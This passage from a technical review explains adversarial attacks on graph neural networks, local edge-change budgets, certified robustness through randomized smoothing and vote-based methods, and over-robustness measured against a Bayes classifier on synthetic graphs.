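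Gosch and colleagues checked whether attacks concentrate their changes in this way. They attacked a GCN on Cora-ML, another citation network, with global budgets of 10% and 25%, and compared the number of changes at each successfully attacked node with the number of links it originally had. They write in the text that a majority of these nodes had more changes than links, but in the figure caption they refer only to a notable amount. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three links, so two or three changes are often enough to outnumber them.

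The paper also illustrates how loose global budgets are, but its figure is twice the correct one. It gives 5% of Cora-ML's edges as 798 changes and the average degree as 5.68. But 798 is 5% of 15,960, which is the sum of the degrees of the graph's 2,810 nodes, and that sum counts each edge twice. Cora-ML therefore has about 7,980 edges, and 5% of them is 399, which matches the formula for $\Delta$. According to the paper, earlier budgets are commonly at least 100 times the average degree. In this example the ratio is 70 rather than 140, but 399 changes is still far more than a typical node's neighbourhood could withstand.

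### Caps at each node

To prevent such concentration, Gosch and colleagues added a local budget to the global one, capping the edge changes at each node at half its degree, rounded down. For arXiv, they used a quarter of the degree. The table compares these caps with Nettack's budget for attacking the same node alone.

| Links of the node | Nettack: degree plus two | Half the degree | A quarter of the degree |
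|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| 100 | 102 | 50 | 25 |

The half-degree cap also limits the total number of changes. The local budgets add up to at most half the sum of the degrees, which is the number of edges. Each change uses two units of local budget, one from each endpoint, so the attacker can change at most half as many edges as the graph has, or 2,639 on Cora. A global budget above 50% would have no effect.

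A node with one link has a local budget of zero, so the attacker can neither delete that link nor add another. With the quarter-degree cap, the same is true of nodes with two or three links. The attacker can still affect these nodes' predictions by changing their neighbours' other edges.

This protection suits some applications poorly. In Dai and colleagues' credit-scoring example, a fraudster with one contact might add two creditworthy ones. That change lies outside the perturbation set, so training never prepares the network for it.

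The case for having a local cap is stronger than the case for setting it at half a node's degree. Gosch and colleagues argue that making more edge changes at a node than its degree often alters its correct label, and they found that a network trained without local caps learned to almost ignore the edges. Both are reasons to avoid very loose caps, but neither shows that the cap should be half the degree. Gosch and colleagues call that choice "reasonable" and acknowledge that there is no clear strategy for finding the best local budget, which experts in each application have to set.

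A budget of half a node's degree can also be enough to change most predictions. Geisler and colleagues attacked single nodes with budgets of a quarter, half and all of their degree, excluding nodes whose budget would have been less than one edge. On Cora-ML, they changed a GCN's prediction for 38%, 65% and 96% of the targets. On arXiv, a quarter of the degree was enough for 92% of the targets, and half was enough for all of them. This may be why Gosch and colleagues chose a stricter cap for arXiv, although they do not explain the difference.

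### The projected gradient attack

The damage depends heavily on which edges the attacker picks. Xu and colleagues compared several attacks on a GCN that could each change 5% of Cora's edges. DICE, which randomly deletes edges within classes and adds edges between them, raised the error from 18.2% to 18.9%. Their own attack, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method for attacking images, raised it to 28.0%. This is the PGD attack in the comparison by Hussain and colleagues.

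To make small steps possible for edges, Xu and colleagues give every pair of nodes a variable $s_{ij}$, where 1 means that the attacker flips the pair and 0 means that it stays as it is. They then relax the problem by allowing every value between 0 and 1. The altered adjacency matrix becomes

$$\tilde A_{ij} = A_{ij} + (1-2A_{ij})\,s_{ij}.$$

If $s_{ij}=0.3$, a missing edge becomes an edge of weight 0.3, and an existing edge keeps a weight of 0.7. A GCN's averaging formula also works with fractional weights, so a program can calculate how the loss changes when $s_{ij}$ increases slightly. On Cora, the program does this for 3,665,278 variables at once.

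Each round of the attack starts with a gradient step, which moves all the variables in the direction that raises the loss:

$$a_{ij} = s_{ij} + \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{ij}}.$$

Here $L$ is the network's loss and $\eta$ is the step size. The new values usually exceed the budget, and some fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A projection replaces them with the closest permitted values. It subtracts a number $\mu$ from every $a_{ij}$, then clips the results by setting negative ones to 0 and those above 1 to 1. If clipping alone brings the values within the budget, $\mu$ is 0. Otherwise the program finds the $\mu$ for which the clipped values add up to exactly $\Delta$ by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

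Suppose there are four candidate flips, a budget of two, and values of 1.4, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 after the gradient step. Clipping alone would leave a total of 2.7. Subtracting $\mu=0.25$ from each value before clipping gives 1, 0.65, 0.35 and 0, which add up to two. The weakest candidate is now at zero, and the next round can raise or lower the others.

After the last round, the program uses the values as probabilities to draw a graph in which each pair is either flipped or left unchanged. In the example, it always flips the first pair, flips the second with 65% probability and flips the third with 35% probability. About 23% of the draws flip all three and exceed the budget. Xu and colleagues make 20 draws, discard those over the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest. Geisler and colleagues replace the first draw with the $\Delta$ pairs that have the highest values, so at least one graph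 is always within the budget.

For adversarial training, Xu and colleagues ran 20 of these rounds before each update of the network's weights. They needed 1,000 updates, compared with 200 for ordinary training, so the attack alone took 20,000 gradient steps. Their training algorithm omits the final draw, so the network learns from graphs with fractional edges but is tested on graphs in which every edge is either present or absent.

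### Searching random blocks of node pairs

The attack needs a variable for every possible edge, including those that don't exist, to calculate the effect of adding them. Its memory use therefore grows with the square of the number of nodes. One full matrix for Pubmed's 19,717 papers takes 1.56 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, and an attack based on it takes around 20 gigabytes, according to Geisler and colleagues. For arXiv, the matrix alone would take 115 gigabytes. Gosch and colleagues estimate that training on arXiv with Xu and colleagues' method would need several terabytes.

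Geisler and colleagues avoid this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD). It relies on the final attack changing only a few pairs, so that most of the variables end up at zero. The method draws a random block of $b$ pairs and treats all other pairs as unchanged. It then takes a gradient step and projects onto the global budget as before, but only for the pairs in the block.

After the projection, the program replaces pairs whose value is zero with new random pairs. If more than half of the pairs in the block still have positive values, it also removes those with the lowest values until it can replace half of the block. Promising edges therefore stay in the block while the program tries new ones. After a set number of rounds, the program stops drawing new pairs and only refines the values of those it has. Before drawing the final graph, it restores the pairs and values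 from the round with the highest loss.

Memory use now grows with $b$ rather than with the number of all pairs. Gosch and colleagues used blocks of 500,000 pairs for most graphs and 3 million for arXiv. A block of 500,000 covers about 14% of the pairs in Cora, but 3 million is only 0.02% of arXiv's roughly 14 billion pairs. Even replacing the entire block in each of their 400 testing rounds would cover at most about 8% of arXiv's pairs.

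The attack can work well despite this because it does not need one particular edge. Geisler and colleagues found that on small graphs it was about as strong as the full version for a wide range of block sizes, and sometimes stronger. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, where extra rounds could make up for small blocks. The results of Jo and colleagues also suggest that damaging edges are plentiful.

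### Adding local caps to the search

PR-BCD can handle only a global budget, because its projection subtracts the same number from all the values, which does not control how many edges change at each node. Finding the closest values that also satisfy thousands of local caps is much harder. Gosch and colleagues therefore developed locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), which uses the same random blocks but replaces the projection with an approximate solution to a knapsack problem. A knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit. Here the items are candidate flips, and there is one limit for the graph and one for each node.

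The program sorts the candidates by their values after the gradient step and goes through them from highest to lowest. It accepts a flip if the global budget and the local budgets of both of its nodes have room for it, and deducts it from all three. Otherwise it skips the flip. At the end of the attack, each accepted flip counts as a whole edge, so the final graph respects every cap. Most of the computation is sorting at most $b$ values, and training on arXiv needed less than 20 gigabytes.

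This greedy choice can be poor. Suppose papers $p$, $q$, $r$ and $t$ can each have one change, and the candidate flips are $q$–$r$, with a value of 0.9, and $p$–$q$ and $r$–$t$, with a value of 0.8 each. The program accepts $q$–$r$, which uses up the budgets of $q$ and $r$ and blocks the other two flips. Choosing $p$–$q$ and $r$–$t$ would have given a total value of 1.6.

Gosch and colleagues tested the greedy method by removing the local caps from LR-BCD, and found that the resulting attack was about as strong as PR-BCD on Cora-ML. This supports the method in general, but without local caps, one flip cannot block another by using up a node's cap, so the test does not measure how much blocking weakens the attack.

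A normally trained GCN classified 82.5% of the test papers in Cora-ML correctly. An attack with a global budget of 10% lowered its accuracy to 57.4% without local caps and to 59.2% with them. The caps weakened the attack by less than two percentage points, even though attacks without them often changed more edges at a node than the node originally had. The attacker must have found nearly as damaging changes elsewhere. With a global budget of 25%, the caps made a larger difference: accuracy fell to 38.0% without them and to 48.5% with them.

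### Where the search misses the worst case

Every graph that satisfies both the global and local budgets also satisfies the global one, so a perfect search would do at least as much damage without local caps as with them. Gosch and colleagues' results for the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, show that PR-BCD can do less damage without the caps. The table gives the accuracy of normally trained GATs under attacks with a global budget of 25%.

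| Graph | PR-BCD, global budget only | LR-BCD, global and local budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 35.7% | 29.4% |
| Cora | 43.5% | 36.2% |
| Cora-ML | 33.1% | 27.1% |

The attack with fewer options did six to seven points more damage on all three graphs. The exact gaps are uncertain because these are averages over three random splits with errors of several points, but PR-BCD evidently failed to find more damaging graphs that it was allowed to choose. The full PGD attack has the same weakness. When Geisler and colleagues compared attacks on Cora-ML with a 10% budget, PGD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2%, while a greedy attack that flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each random block lowered it to 62.2%.

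The relaxation is one source of error because it allows fractional edge flips. The search may assign a value of one half to each of 526 candidate flips, which fits a budget of 263. A network may misclassify many nodes when all 526 flips are half applied, but no permitted graph can include all of them in full, and applying a random half may cause far fewer misclassifications. Geisler and colleagues recommend monitoring this gap between the relaxed and actual results.

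Gradients can also give a poor estimate of a whole edge's effect, because they describe only a tiny change. Suppose the attacker links two papers that have three links each. If the new edge has weight $w$, each paper enters the other's average with a weight of $w/(4+w)$. Extrapolating from the gradient at $w=0$ gives a contribution of 1/4 for a whole edge, but the actual contribution is 1/5. For two papers with one link each, the estimate is 1/2 and the actual contribution is 1/3. The error is largest at nodes with few links, which are the easiest to attack.

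The loss that guides the search matters as well. Xu and colleagues used the cross-entropy for adversarial training, which keeps growing as the network becomes more certain of a wrong answer. An attack can therefore raise it by spending its budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies. Geisler and colleagues found that the cross-entropy sometimes increased during an attack while the accuracy did not fall. They proposed a different loss for each node,

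$$\tanh\left(\max_{c\neq y} z_c - z_y\right),$$

where $z_y$ is the network's score for the correct class and $z_c$ its score for another class. This function is steepest where the two scores are equal and almost flat where one is far ahead, so the attack concentrates on nodes whose predictions are close to changing. On Citeseer, PGD with a 10% budget lowered a GCN's accuracy to 64.3% with the cross-entropy and to 59.4% with this loss.

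Training repeats the attack at every update, so the search is also much shorter than in a careful test. Gosch and colleagues used 20 rounds for each training attack and at least 400 for each test attack. The network therefore learns from graphs that may be considerably less damaging than the worst ones in the perturbation set. A longer search at test time gets closer to the worst case but can still miss it. Geisler and colleagues note that accuracy under such an attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and that a lower bound requires a certificate.

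## How many edge changes a prediction provably survives

A certificate is a proof that no edge changes within a stated budget can alter a prediction. The largest budget for which the proof works is the prediction's certified radius.

The certified radius and the attacker's budget are both upper limits on a number of edge changes, but researchers choose the budget, whereas the radius follows from the model. A network that ignores the edges has an unlimited radius on every graph, which is no evidence about whether a paper's topic would stay the same after unlimited rewiring. Certificates therefore can't supply the principled cap that Liu and colleagues found missing. They can only show how well a trained network withstands attacks within a cap justified in another way.

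### A vote over noisy graphs

Early certificates for edge changes applied only to a few kinds of network. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, introduced one that works for any GNN, because it uses only the network's outputs. Their method, sparse randomised smoothing, replaces a single prediction with a vote:

1. Make a noisy copy of the graph by deleting each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and linking each unlinked pair of nodes with probability $p_+$.
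2. Run the network on the copy and record the class it predicts for the node.
3. Repeat this many times and predict the class with the most votes.
4. Calculate a lower confidence limit for $p$, the share of votes that this class would get from infinitely many copies.
5. Work out the lowest share the class could have if an attacker had changed the graph before step 1. If it is above one half, the prediction is certified.

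The last step is possible because an attack changes only how often each noisy copy occurs. If the attacker adds an edge, more of the copies contain it, but the network's prediction on any one copy stays the same.

The two separate probabilities matter because real graphs are sparse. Bojchevski and colleagues calculate that flipping each pair of nodes in Cora-ML with 1% probability would give each node about 28 random links, compared with about six real ones. With separate probabilities, the noise can delete many edges and add relatively few.

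### The calculation for one edge

Gosch and colleagues used $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$. For any one pair of nodes, this noise produces the following copies:

| Graph before the noise | Copies with the edge | Copies without the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Edge present | 40% | 60% |
| Edge absent | 1% | 99% |

Suppose the attacker deletes an edge. The copies then follow the second row of the table instead of the first. The leading class has a share $p$ of the votes on the clean graph, but $p$ doesn't determine which copies those votes come from, so the proof has to cover the worst case. In the worst case, the class wins on every copy with the edge, because these copies almost disappear after the attack. It gets the rest of its votes, $p-0.4$, from copies without the edge, which become $0.99/0.6=1.65$ times as common. Its share after the attack is therefore at least

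$$0.01+1.65\,(p-0.4).$$

This is above one half if $p$ is above 0.697, so the class needs about 70% of the votes to certify one deletion.

If the attacker adds an edge, the copies go from the second row to the first. Now the worst case is a network that votes for the leading class only on copies without the edge, which fall from 99% of the total to 60%. For $p$ up to 0.99, the class keeps a share of at least

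$$\frac{0.60}{0.99}\,p,$$

which is above one half if $p$ is above 0.825. One addition therefore requires about 83% of the votes.

For an attack with $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions, the method groups the copies by $q$, the number of attacked pairs that the noise has flipped in the clean graph. Every copy in a group has the same ratio between its probability under the clean graph and its probability under the attacked one:

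$$\eta_q=\left(\frac{1-p_-}{p_+}\right)^{r_d-q}\left(\frac{1-p_+}{p_-}\right)^{r_a-q}.$$

A program assigns groups to the leading class, starting with the highest ratios, until they account for its share $p$. It then adds up how common those groups are after the attack. There are only $r_a+r_d+1$ groups, regardless of the graph's size. In an earlier method, the number of groups could grow with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

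With the same noise, the vote shares needed rise quickly:

| Attack | Vote share needed |
|---|---|
| 1 deletion | 69.7% |
| 5 deletions | 95.9% |
| 1 addition | 82.5% |
| 3 additions | 99.0% |

These figures assume all the other votes went to a single rival class. Bojchevski and colleagues also derived a version with a separate limit for the runner-up, which can certify some predictions where the top class has a lower share of the votes.

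### Why additions are harder to certify

If an attacker deletes an edge, 60% of the copies of the clean graph already lacked it, so the original vote provides plenty of evidence about how the network behaves without it. An edge the attacker adds appears in only 1% of the clean copies but in 40% of the copies made after the attack. The network could misclassify every copy containing that edge, and the original vote would barely change.

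Bojchevski and colleagues give another reason: most nodes have few edges, so adding a few to nodes of another class is enough to mislead a network. That would make additions harder to withstand than deletions even if the noise treated both alike.

A higher $p_+$ provides more evidence about new edges, but it also adds more random edges, which obscure the real ones. The version of Citeseer with 2,110 papers has 3,757 edges. The noise level Gosch and colleagues used leaves about 1,500 of them and adds about 22,000 random ones.

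Bojchevski and colleagues used these same probabilities in experiments on node features. When they perturbed features and edges together, they used much weaker edge noise, with $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.00002$. On Cora-ML, that adds only about 79 random edges. But the same calculation then certifies one addition only if the vote share is more than 99.998%, so at most 16 votes in a million may go to other classes.

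The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, up to about three in 100,000 copies could still get a different answer, at a confidence level of 95%. With the noise that Gosch and colleagues used, this means that no network could be certified for more than six additions. The limit for deletions is about 18.

### Certified accuracy on Citeseer

Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the vote classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least the stated number of changes. Gosch and colleagues measured it on Citeseer with 100,000 copies. The table includes GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give near and distant neighbours, and Soft Median GDC, an existing defence that replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median. The adversarially trained networks learned from attacks with both global and local budgets.

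| Network | Training | No change | 3 additions | 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | ordinary | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GCN | adversarial | 35.3% | 12.4% | 17.9% |
| Soft Median GDC | ordinary | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN | ordinary | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| GPRGNN | adversarial | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |

These are averages over three random splits, and some are very uncertain, such as the GCN's 38.3%, which has a standard error of 11.5 points. But the differences for three edge additions are much larger than their standard errors.

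The ordinary GCN does badly mainly because of the noise. Without noise, it classified 72.0% of the test papers correctly. The proof allows for the worst network that could have produced the same votes, and the actual GCN may be much more robust, so its 1.7% for three additions doesn't mean that an attacker could change nearly all the other predictions with three edges. Bojchevski and colleagues list this worst-case assumption as a limitation, along with the method ignoring the similarity between neighbouring nodes' predictions.

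Adversarial training raised certified accuracy for three added edges by 10.7 points for the GCN and by 25 points for GPRGNN. Replacing the GCN with GPRGNN, without adversarial training, raised it by 42.4 points. The choice of network therefore mattered more than the training, which fits the suspicion that the GCN's fixed averaging is a large part of the problem.

A higher certified accuracy isn't always better, because a network can achieve it by relying less on the edges. GPRGNN's certified accuracy for three edge additions was 70.7% when it trained without local caps and 69.1% with them. The difference is about as large as the standard error of each figure, so it may be due to chance. But in the work of Gosch and colleagues, a GPRGNN trained without local caps learned to almost ignore the edges, which would raise its certified accuracy.

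The certificates also cover far smaller attacks than the usual tests use. A certificate for three additions covers three added edges in the whole graph, although the attacker may choose a different three for each node. An attack on all the test papers with a 10% budget would make a few dozen changes, so the 69.1% is not a lower bound on accuracy under such an attack.

### Cleaning the noisy graphs

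More noise allows larger certificates but leaves the network with a worse graph. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tries to repair each noisy copy before passing it to the network. It uses $p_+=0.2$ and $p_-=0.6$ to certify additions. At these settings, certifying 20 additions requires a vote share of about 97.8%, less than certifying three requires when $p_+$ is 0.01.

The resulting Citeseer graph has about 444,000 random edges, or roughly 420 per paper, and only 1,500 of its real ones. An ordinary GCN's accuracy on this graph was 14.7%, below the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six classes. Its certified accuracy for 20 additions was also 14.7%, presumably because it gave nearly every paper the same class and no small number of edges could change that.

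The repair relies on node features, which the attacker cannot change in this setting. The most successful of three variants, SimAug, calculates the similarity of nodes $u$ and $v$ as

$$S_{uv}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\cos\left(w_k\circ x_u,\ w_k\circ x_v\right),$$

where $x_u$ and $x_v$ are their feature vectors. Each $w_k$ is a list of learned weights, one per feature, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. SimAug learns the weights by distinguishing linked from unlinked pairs in the training graph. It then deletes edges between dissimilar nodes from each noisy copy and links pairs that are very similar, with thresholds that depend on the amount of noise. The similarities need calculating only once, so the repair adds little work.

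Because the repair step and the GCN together are just another base network, the certificate of Bojchevski and colleagues applies to them without changes. Lai and colleagues tested the combination on papers that were absent from the training graph, using 10,000 copies:

| Graph | GCN, no change | GCN, 20 additions | With SimAug, no change | With SimAug, 20 additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 14.7% | 14.7% | 70.9% | 70.9% |
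| Cora-ML | 14.0% | 14.0% | 75.0% | 71.2% |
| Pubmed | out of memory | out of memory | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The paper's headline 437% improvement in clean accuracy on Cora-ML is relative to a GCN that had already failed. The comparison for deletions is more informative because the GCN still worked when the noise only deleted edges ($p_-=0.8$, $p_+=0$). In that setting, SimAug raised clean accuracy on Citeseer from 70.0% to 73.8% and certified accuracy for 20 deletions from 51.7% to 60.8%.

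It isn't clear how much of the accuracy under heavy noise still comes from citations. On Citeseer, the repaired copies had a homophily of 0.895, compared with 0.803 in the original graph. SimAug therefore built a graph whose links follow the papers' words more closely than the original links did. That would explain why 20 additions made no difference to certified accuracy. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the repair helps less when the features are missing or uninformative.

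*AuditVotes* also discards votes in which the network has low confidence. With this filter, certified accuracy for 20 added edges on Citeseer rose to 72.6%. The paper offers a proof that the certificate remains valid with any filter. The proof assumes that filtering does not change how likely the different groups of copies are, and a counterexample shows why this assumption matters.

Suppose again that $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$, and that we draw 10,000 copies of a graph without a certain edge. About 9,900 copies lack the edge. Suppose the filter keeps 990 of these, which all vote for class A, and all 100 copies with the edge, which vote for class B. Class A then has 91% of the remaining votes, more than the 82.5% needed to certify one addition. But if the attacker adds the edge to the graph, only about 6,000 copies lack it. The filter keeps 600 of these and all 4,000 copies with the edge,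 so class B wins with 87% of the votes. The filter may behave better in practice, but its results don't have the same guarantee as those of the repair alone.

### Certificates without random noise

Deterministic certificates avoid both the noise and the sampling error. GNNCert, a 2024 method, divides the edges into a fixed number of groups according to which two nodes they connect. The network classifies a node once with each group of edges, and the class with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting one edge affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. If a class leads by 18 votes to 2, it still leads by at least 11 to 9 after seven changes. Lai and colleagues also combined GNNCert with their repair step.

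With 20 groups on Cora-ML, GNNCert classified 68.3% of the test papers correctly and had a certified accuracy of 65.1% for seven edge changes. The repair step raised these figures to 77.0% and 74.2%. Dividing the edges leaves very few in each group. Before the repair, a paper with five links has none in at least 15 of the 20 groups, so at least 15 of its votes depend only on its own words. This helps explain why the attacker can do so little and why GNNCert alone is less accurate than an ordinary GCN.

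AGNNCert, a 2025 extension of the approach, scales to a graph of about 2.4 million Amazon products. Lai and colleagues report that, with 100 groups, it classified 84.2% of the test products correctly and had a certified accuracy of 83.0% for 30 edge changes. The products have about 50 links each on average, so each group has about half a link per product.

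## When a permitted edge change alters the correct label

Caps on edge changes are supposed to stop the attacker from altering the correct label, but this is hard to check on a citation network. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch and colleagues therefore studied artificial graphs generated from known probabilities. On such a graph, a program can calculate a node's most likely label before and after any edge change.

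### Graphs with a known answer

The graphs come from the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which creates nodes one at a time and assigns each to one of two classes with equal probability. It draws each node's features from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ for one class, mean $-\mu$ for the other, and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. It then links the node to each earlier node with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. If $p$ is larger than $q$, the graph has homophily.

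Gosch and colleagues generated graphs of 1,000 nodes and chose $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$ to match Cora. The average node has 3.18 links to its own class and 0.74 to the other. The corresponding averages in Cora, which has seven classes rather than two, are 3.16 and 0.74. $K$ is the distance between the two class means in units of $\sigma$, so it controls how informative the features are about a node's class. The researchers generated ten graphs for each of eight values of $K$ and, in 1,000 separate trials per graph, added one new node as the attacker's target.

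The Bayes classifier $g$ picks the most probable class for the new node $v$, given the features $X$, the edges $A$ and the classes $y$ of all the other nodes:

$$g(G)_v=\arg\max_{c\in\{0,1\}}P(y_v=c\mid X,A,y).$$

No classifier with the same information can be right more often on average than the Bayes classifier $g$. Gosch and colleagues therefore use $g$ to judge what a graph implies about a node. If an edge change alters $g$'s answer, they count the correct label as changed. The Bayes classifier still makes mistakes: at $K=1$, it classifies about 91.7% of the new nodes correctly, and about 68.4% if it can use only their features.

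### How many edges it takes

The Bayes classifier adds up evidence. Its log-odds in favour of a class are the logarithm of that class's probability divided by the other's, so a positive value means that the class is more likely. For a node with $n_{\text{same}}$ neighbours in its own class and $n_{\text{diff}}$ in the other, the log-odds in favour of its own class are approximately

$$s=e+(n_{\text{same}}-n_{\text{diff}})\,\ln\frac{p}{q}.$$

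Here $e$ is the evidence from the node's features. With the chosen probabilities, $\ln(p/q)=\ln 4.2\approx 1.44$, so each neighbour shifts the log-odds by 1.44 towards its own class. Each missing link shifts the log-odds by only about 0.005, and these shifts nearly cancel out when the two classes are equally large.

Suppose a node has three neighbours, all in its own class, and feature evidence of 0.5. The attacker adds links to nodes of the other class:

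| Links added | Log-odds of the original class | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.82 | 99% |
| 1 | 3.38 | 97% |
| 2 | 1.94 | 87% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 4 | −0.94 | 28% |

The node keeps its label after three added links to the other class and loses it after the fourth. Deleting a link to its own class has the same effect as adding one to the other class, so any mix of four such changes would also change the label. Gosch and colleagues prove that no other kind of edge change at the node alters the Bayes classifier's output with fewer changes.

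Feature evidence averages $K^2/2$, with a standard deviation of $K$, so the average is 0.5 at $K=1$. On average, the features provide as much evidence as about three links at $K=3$ and almost nine at $K=5$.

### Adversarial and over-robust examples

With a judge for the correct label, Gosch and colleagues can distinguish two ways in which a classifier $f$ can fail. Both definitions require that $f$ agrees with $g$ on the original graph, $f(G)_v=g(G)_v$, since otherwise $f$ was wrong before the attack. An altered graph $\tilde G$ in the perturbation set is an adversarial example if

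$$g(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v\quad\text{and}\quad f(\tilde G)_v\neq g(G)_v,$$

which means that the correct label has stayed the same but the prediction has changed. It is an over-robust example if

$$g(\tilde G)_v\neq g(G)_v\quad\text{and}\quad f(\tilde G)_v=g(G)_v,$$

so that the correct label has changed but the prediction has not. In the example above, a network that changes its prediction after two added links has an adversarial example, and one that still predicts the original class after four has an over-robust example.

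A conventional robustness test compares every prediction with the original label, so it counts the over-robust prediction as a success.

### How often the label changes

Gosch and colleagues measured how often common budgets allow the correct label to change by using each target's full budget to link it to nodes of the other class. The table shows the Bayes classifier's accuracy before the attack and the share of targets whose correct label changed.

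| $K$ | Accuracy from features alone | Accuracy with edges | Label changed: 1 edge | 3 edges | Degree | Degree plus two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

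The formula for $s$ shows why Nettack's budget, a node's degree plus two, is so permissive. If all of a node's links go to its own class, adding the same number of links to the other class cancels them out, and the remaining two bring the log-odds to $e-2.88$. At $K=1$, fewer than one node in 100 has enough feature evidence to keep its label. The label is even easier to change if the node already had a link to the other class.

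If the edge budget equals a node's degree, a node whose links all go to its own class keeps its label as long as its features favour that class. But if one of its original links goes to the other class, the attacker can give that class a two-link advantage.

In their later paper on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues capped edge changes at half a node's degree, but this doesn't rule out label changes either. A node with three links to its own class and one to the other is allowed two changes, which are enough to cancel out the evidence from its links. The correct label then depends only on the node's features, which at $K=1$ point to the wrong class for about 31% of nodes. The half-degree cap does protect nodes in uniform neighbourhoods much better than a cap equal to the degree.

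Requiring the attacker to preserve the degree distribution hardly reduces over-robustness. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without its degree test on a second kind of artificial graph, whose degrees follow a power law, and found almost no difference.

### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

The share of a network's robustness that is over-robustness depends on how many edge changes it withstands. Gosch and colleagues count these changes for each node, divide by the node's degree and average the results, which gives the conventional robustness $R(f)$. For $R(f,g)$, they stop counting once the correct label changes. Over-robustness is the share of the conventional figure that this removes:

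$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a network keeps its prediction for a node with four links through four edge changes, but the correct label stays the same through only the first two. Half of the network's measured robustness at that node is over-robustness, because the prediction should have changed when the label did.

The table gives this share for a GCN at $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to each node's degree. The first attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. GR-BCD is the greedy gradient attack by Geisler and colleagues. The last column is for a GCN combined with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges.

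| Attack | GCN | GCN with label propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Links to similar nodes of the other class | 30.3% | 20.9% |
| Nettack | 11.4% | 3.6% |
| GR-BCD | 7.6% | 1.9% |

Stronger attacks reveal less over-robustness because they usually change the GCN's prediction before the correct label changes. A GCN can therefore be too sensitive to some edges and not sensitive enough to others. Adding links to nodes with similar features barely changes the feature averages it computes, even if those nodes are labeled as the other class.

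Weak attacks can also distort comparisons between methods. When the attack added random links to the other class, label propagation without a neural network looked like the least robust method by a wide margin. When Gosch and colleagues counted only the links added before the correct label changed, it was the most robust for $K\le 0.5$. With GR-BCD, which adapts to each neural network, the conventional and corrected rankings were similar. A conventional test is therefore more trustworthy if it uses a strong adaptive attack.

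### Label propagation as a remedy

Label propagation lowers over-robustness by using information that a GCN does not receive as input, the known labels of a node's neighbours. It starts from a matrix $Y$ with a row for each node. A labelled node's row has a 1 for its class and a 0 for the other, and an unlabelled node's row contains the GCN's predicted probabilities. The method then repeats the step

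$$F^{(t)}=\alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F^{(t-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,Y,$$

where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. Each step mixes a node's own row of $Y$ with a weighted combination of its neighbours' current values, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. After the last step, the prediction is the class with the highest value.

This also made the GCN more accurate where the edges mattered most. At $K=0.5$, its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 86.1%, close to the Bayes classifier's 90.3%. Label propagation without the GCN reached 89.2%, so most of the improvement came from using the labels. Gosch and colleagues conclude that the method does not harm accuracy, but in their results the GCN lost about one percentage point at $K=3$ and above, where the features alone already predict the label well.

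The method also had unusually good conditions, because the researchers knew the class of every existing node, unlike in the usual Cora experiment.

### Why resisting label changes costs accuracy

Adversarial training uses the original label for every graph in the perturbation set. If the correct label has changed for some of these graphs, the network learns wrong answers from them.

Suppose a node in class A has one link, to another node in A, and its features add 0.5 to the log-odds for A. A budget of degree plus two allows the attacker to delete that link and add two links to class B. The log-odds for A then fall from 1.94 to −2.38, which gives B a probability of about 92%. Many unattacked nodes in B also have exactly two links, both within B. The training objective penalises the network for predicting B on the altered graph, but B is the correct label for about 92% of unattacked nodes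 with the same features and links. Nothing in the graph distinguishes these nodes from the attacked one.

If the budget equals a node's degree, the attacker can delete all of the node's edges. A network whose predictions never changed within this budget would have to classify every node as if the node had no edges. At $K=1$, its accuracy could not exceed 68.4%, compared with 91.7% for the Bayes classifier. Adversarial training minimises the total loss and doesn't require complete invariance, so the actual drop in accuracy may be smaller.

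### The theorem that no trade-off remains

Gosch and colleagues prove that this conflict disappears if robustness means changing the prediction exactly when the correct label changes. They consider three probabilities for a newly added node. $\mathcal L(f)$ is the probability that $f$ misclassifies it on the unaltered graph, $\mathcal L^{\text{adv}}(f,g)$ is the probability that its perturbation set contains an adversarial example, and $\mathcal L^{\text{over}}(f,g)$ is the probability that it contains an over-robust one. Training then looks for the classifier that minimises

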